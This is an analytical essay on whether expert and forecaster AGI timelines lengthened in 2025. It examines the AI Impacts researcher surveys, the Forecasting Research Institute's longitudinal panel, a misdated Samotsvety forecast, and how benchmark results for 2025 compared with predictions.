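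The AI Futures Project's largest single reason for its later forecast also looks doubtful. In December 2025, the group delayed its date for full coding automation in significant part because it expected AI to help less with research before then. In early 2026 it estimated that AI was helping research only 17% as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for that point, according to a passage quoted on Second Thoughts. But by November it thought METR's figures put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. The change probably reflects better measurement as well as better AI, since the early figure was mostly guesswork. The group had fixed real errors in its equations, but if METR's estimate is about right, the corrected model was too pessimistic.

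Wiblin argued that companies couldn't keep increasing thinking time and reinforcement learning because the world had too few chips. Chips are still scarce, but progress didn't slow in 2026. Todd reports that all four of the methods he had identified in early 2025, including those two, kept working. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research and none of it to faster growth in computing power. AI assistance may be the new method that Wiblin wasn't sure would be ready. If so, the details of his argument about chips were correct, but they didn't justify later dates.

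Critics drew stronger conclusions from the 2025 revisions than the forecasters did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, declared that AGI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he cited Kokotajlo as having come to agree that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind, so Marcus can no longer cite him for support, but Marcus's prediction could still prove right.

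The reason that has held up best is that skill in mathematics and code transfers weakly to messier work. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. The most striking results of the autumn came in mathematics, where software can check a proof. In late November, thezvi's *AI #196* credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with a machine-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Even a correct proof wouldn't show that AI can manage an organisation's unclear goals or notice that a project has gone off course.

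Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is large and growing, based on data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Redwood Research had found a smaller gap in the spring. The time horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and the difference didn't seem to be growing quickly.

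If the gap stayed at a factor of three, it would delay AGI by only about six months, assuming a four-month doubling time. If it grew, real work would follow a slower trend, and dates calculated from METR's tasks would be years too early. Naam's data are more recent, but they cover only a few months and include almost nothing from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. METR's evidence of acceleration comes only from Anthropic.

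## What repeated surveys show

Most AI researchers never publish a predicted date for AGI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016, each time inviting people who had recently published in leading AI venues. It asks them when it will be feasible for unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It also asks when the same will be feasible for every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour.

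Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The dates below are when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 12 Jun – 3 Aug 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 5–24 Oct 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
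| Dec 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates for the first three rounds, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each. The dates for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about AI Impacts' September 2026 study. An early write-up, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gives the first date for 2022 as 2059 instead of 2060.

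Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and again between 2023 and December 2024. Drift alone would have moved them later, since more than a year passed each time. Grace and colleagues tested the 2023 changes among respondents who had named a year for a given probability, and found both statistically significant (p = 0.0001 and p = 0.005).

Changes in who answered probably don't explain the shortening. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two, but authors from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. The response rate then fell from 15% to 10%. According to Portfolio, the study also includes a warning that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If these researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the December 2024 dates are too late.

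Some narrower forecasts did move later. AI Impacts asked the same questions about 32 specific tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the forecast dates moved later for 11 tasks and earlier for 21, with an average shift of one year earlier. However, the surveys were 14 months apart, and forecast dates drift quickly for tasks that people expect within a decade.

### The later date for full automation in 2022

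The forecast date for full automation was 28 years later in the 2022 AI Impacts survey than in the 2016 one. Even if researchers really did come to expect it later, nobody can tell whether this change happened after 2020, because AI Impacts ran no survey in between.

The change is also smaller than it looks in years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives more of the averaged curve for 2023, which reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. (His median differs slightly from the published 2116.) Near the middle of a curve this flat, probability takes three to six years to rise by one percentage point. If the 2016 curve had the same proportions, it rose by only about three to six points between 2136 and 2164, and the six years between surveys would explain about one of those points.

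Whether a few points could be chance depends on how many people answered and how much they disagreed. In 2023, 774 of the 2,778 respondents got the question about full automation. The same share of the earlier rounds would be about 100 people in 2016 and 200 in 2022. They probably disagreed about as much as people can: in the 2023 data, Adamczewski found one big cluster of probabilities near 0% for the years 2080 and 2100, and another near 100%. With a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the two rounds is

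$$\sqrt{\frac{45^2}{100}+\frac{45^2}{200}}\approx 5.5\text{ points}.$$

The actual difference is about that size or smaller, so sampling alone could easily have produced it.

Question wording adds further doubt. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* mentions a small number of changes to the questions since 2016, and the answers are very sensitive to wording. In every round, respondents have put full automation of occupations at least 56 years later than high-level machine intelligence, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by certain years put it 34 years away.

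A bias that is the same in every round cancels out when we compare rounds, so these effects don't explain the 28 years by themselves. They suggest that few respondents have a firm date in mind, so a small change of wording could move the answer a long way. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70, but the mean was about 784,000 because some people entered enormous numbers.

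The date for high-level machine intelligence moved slightly earlier over the same six years, though the two questions describe almost the same event. This earlier shift also makes a general rise in pessimism less likely.

The case for pessimism is stronger for particular skills. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds, as did three of the four specific occupations (surgeon, lorry driver and shop salesperson, but not AI researcher). Six years of drift would move many of these dates later anyway, so a proper test would need the 2016 curve for each task.

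### What a survey every year or so can miss

The December 2024 round was too early to provide evidence on whether timelines lengthened in 2025. Its respondents answered before GPT-5, *AI 2027* and, in some cases, perhaps the o3 announcement of 20 December. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the results, so the date of 2042 appeared in the news in October 2026 as if it were current.

Repeated surveys don't detect a shift toward later dates if it begins and reverses between two rounds. For example, forecasts on the strong question swung by seven years between July and September 2022. AI Impacts stopped accepting answers on 3 August that year and didn't survey anyone again until October 2023, long after the swing had reversed.

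The 2025 lengthening lasted longer. On Metaculus, the part that elapsed time can't explain lasted nearly seven months, so a survey with rounds 14 months apart would have had about an even chance of falling within that period. But even a survey taken when researchers' forecasts were at their latest could have shown nothing unusual, because AI Impacts would have compared the answers with those from December 2024, and on Metaculus the change from that December to the next was no more than drift.

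On the 2023 curve for high-level machine intelligence, one percentage point near the median corresponds to about one year. If the same share of respondents got this question in 2024 as in 2023, the standard error of the difference between the rounds is about 1.4 points. A change therefore has to be at least about three years to stand out from sampling error, and the five-year shortening in December 2024 is well above that.

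For 2025, whether the survey would have detected a shift depends on how researchers would have changed their forecasts. It would have missed a delay of 16 to 24 months, the part of the Metaculus shift that drift can't explain. But if researchers had cut their probabilities by ten percentage points, as Metaculus users did for April 2030, their median would have moved almost a decade later, a change too large to miss.

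### A panel that asks the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem of changing respondents by surveying the same people every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its three-year study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Monthly surveys would be frequent enough to follow an episode like the one in 2025 if the institute asked the same question each time.

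The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It gives no earlier AGI forecast for comparison, so it can't show whether AGI forecasts moved. The "update" in the title refers to a different question, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040.

Panelists answered that question on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (of the century) and agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium). The panelists first answered between June and August 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

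| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The means rose in all three groups, although drift should have lowered forecasts for a fixed year slightly. The change was modest. Of 264 participants, about 15% (40 people) raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% (29 people) lowered it by that much. If raises and cuts were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The clearest shift was among superforecasters, whose most common choice for the likeliest outcome went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

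This is good evidence against a lasting rise in pessimism among these people, but weak evidence about the months between the surveys. Most of the 2025 lengthening on Metaculus had already happened by the first survey, and much of it had reversed by the second. A panelist who followed Metaculus exactly would have given almost the same answer both times, even though their forecast had moved more than a year later in between. People can also expect AI to have more impact by 2040 without changing their date for AGI.

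The panel's AGI date is still a useful baseline for later comparisons. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

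Those dates leave out the other 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast, because 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The experts' conditional dates are 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, so the overall median is about 2057. A future forecast is comparable with the 2050 date only if it uses the same condition.

The question also asks people to predict other panelists' opinions, and the answers are easy to misread. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its report on an earlier question of this kind. The report had presented the share of panelists whom experts expected to choose a "rapid progress" description as the probability of rapid progress.

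### A Samotsvety forecast with the wrong date

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with excellent records on other questions. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) dates one of the group's forecasts to January 2026, giving a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. If that date were right, this would be a rare case of an established group repeating its forecast after AGI timelines lengthened in 2025.

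The forecast of a 10% chance by 2026 and 50% by 2041 is much more likely to be Samotsvety's update of January 2023 than a forecast from January 2026. In January 2026, it would have meant a 10% chance within twelve months and then another fifteen years to reach 50%, which is a strange curve for a careful forecaster. The numbers make sense three years earlier, and they fit the chance of about 28% by 2030 that 80,000 Hours attributes to Samotsvety in 2023. The match isn't perfect, because Grace and colleagues give the 2023 median as 2043. The two-year difference could come from different ways of combining the members' forecasts.

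The only revision with a reliable date therefore moved AGI earlier. Samotsvety's 2023 forecast put it considerably sooner than its 2022 forecast did, and there is no sign of a later update to compare with the 2025 shift to longer timelines.

### Whether 2025 gave forecasters a reason to move later

Epoch AI compared the forecasts in AI Digest's survey about progress in 2025 with what happened, which gives a way to check whether the year disappointed people. The survey's 421 respondents were more optimistic than most. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, about the same date as the strong median in February 2025, even though high-level machine intelligence is a more demanding milestone.

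| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

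By Carlsmith's rule, results this close to expectations give forecasters little reason to move their forecasts. Only SWE-bench Verified fell short, though its median forecast was slightly above 87%, the share of problems that at least one of the models Epoch tested had ever solved. The Cybench and revenue results were reasons to move forecasts earlier. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but even with the correct figure, threefold growth, the top of the range that many respondents assumed, would have given only about $19 billion.

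Beyond the passage of time, the benchmark scores gave people with these expectations no good reason to move their AGI dates later. They could still have had another reason. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, unlike the work of a real research team. Someone who had expected high scores to bring equally fast gains on messy work could accept every number in the table and still move their dates later. Revenue counts somewhat against that view, since customers were paying for real use, though revenue also depends on prices and marketing.

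The scores also came too late to show whether the summer's forecasts were reasonable. The RE-Bench result is from Gemini 3 Pro, which was released three months after most of the shift to later dates on Metaculus. A forecaster in July might reasonably have doubted that models would reach that level by December.

Progress that year was roughly as expected and didn't clearly support either side of the argument about AGI. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

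Researchers and experts whose dates were much later had more reason to move them earlier. In 2022, AI Impacts' respondents didn't expect AI to write simple Python programs until about 2027. A year later they moved the date to 2025, although 80,000 Hours thinks models could perhaps already do it. Experts on the newer panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from more recent results that the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
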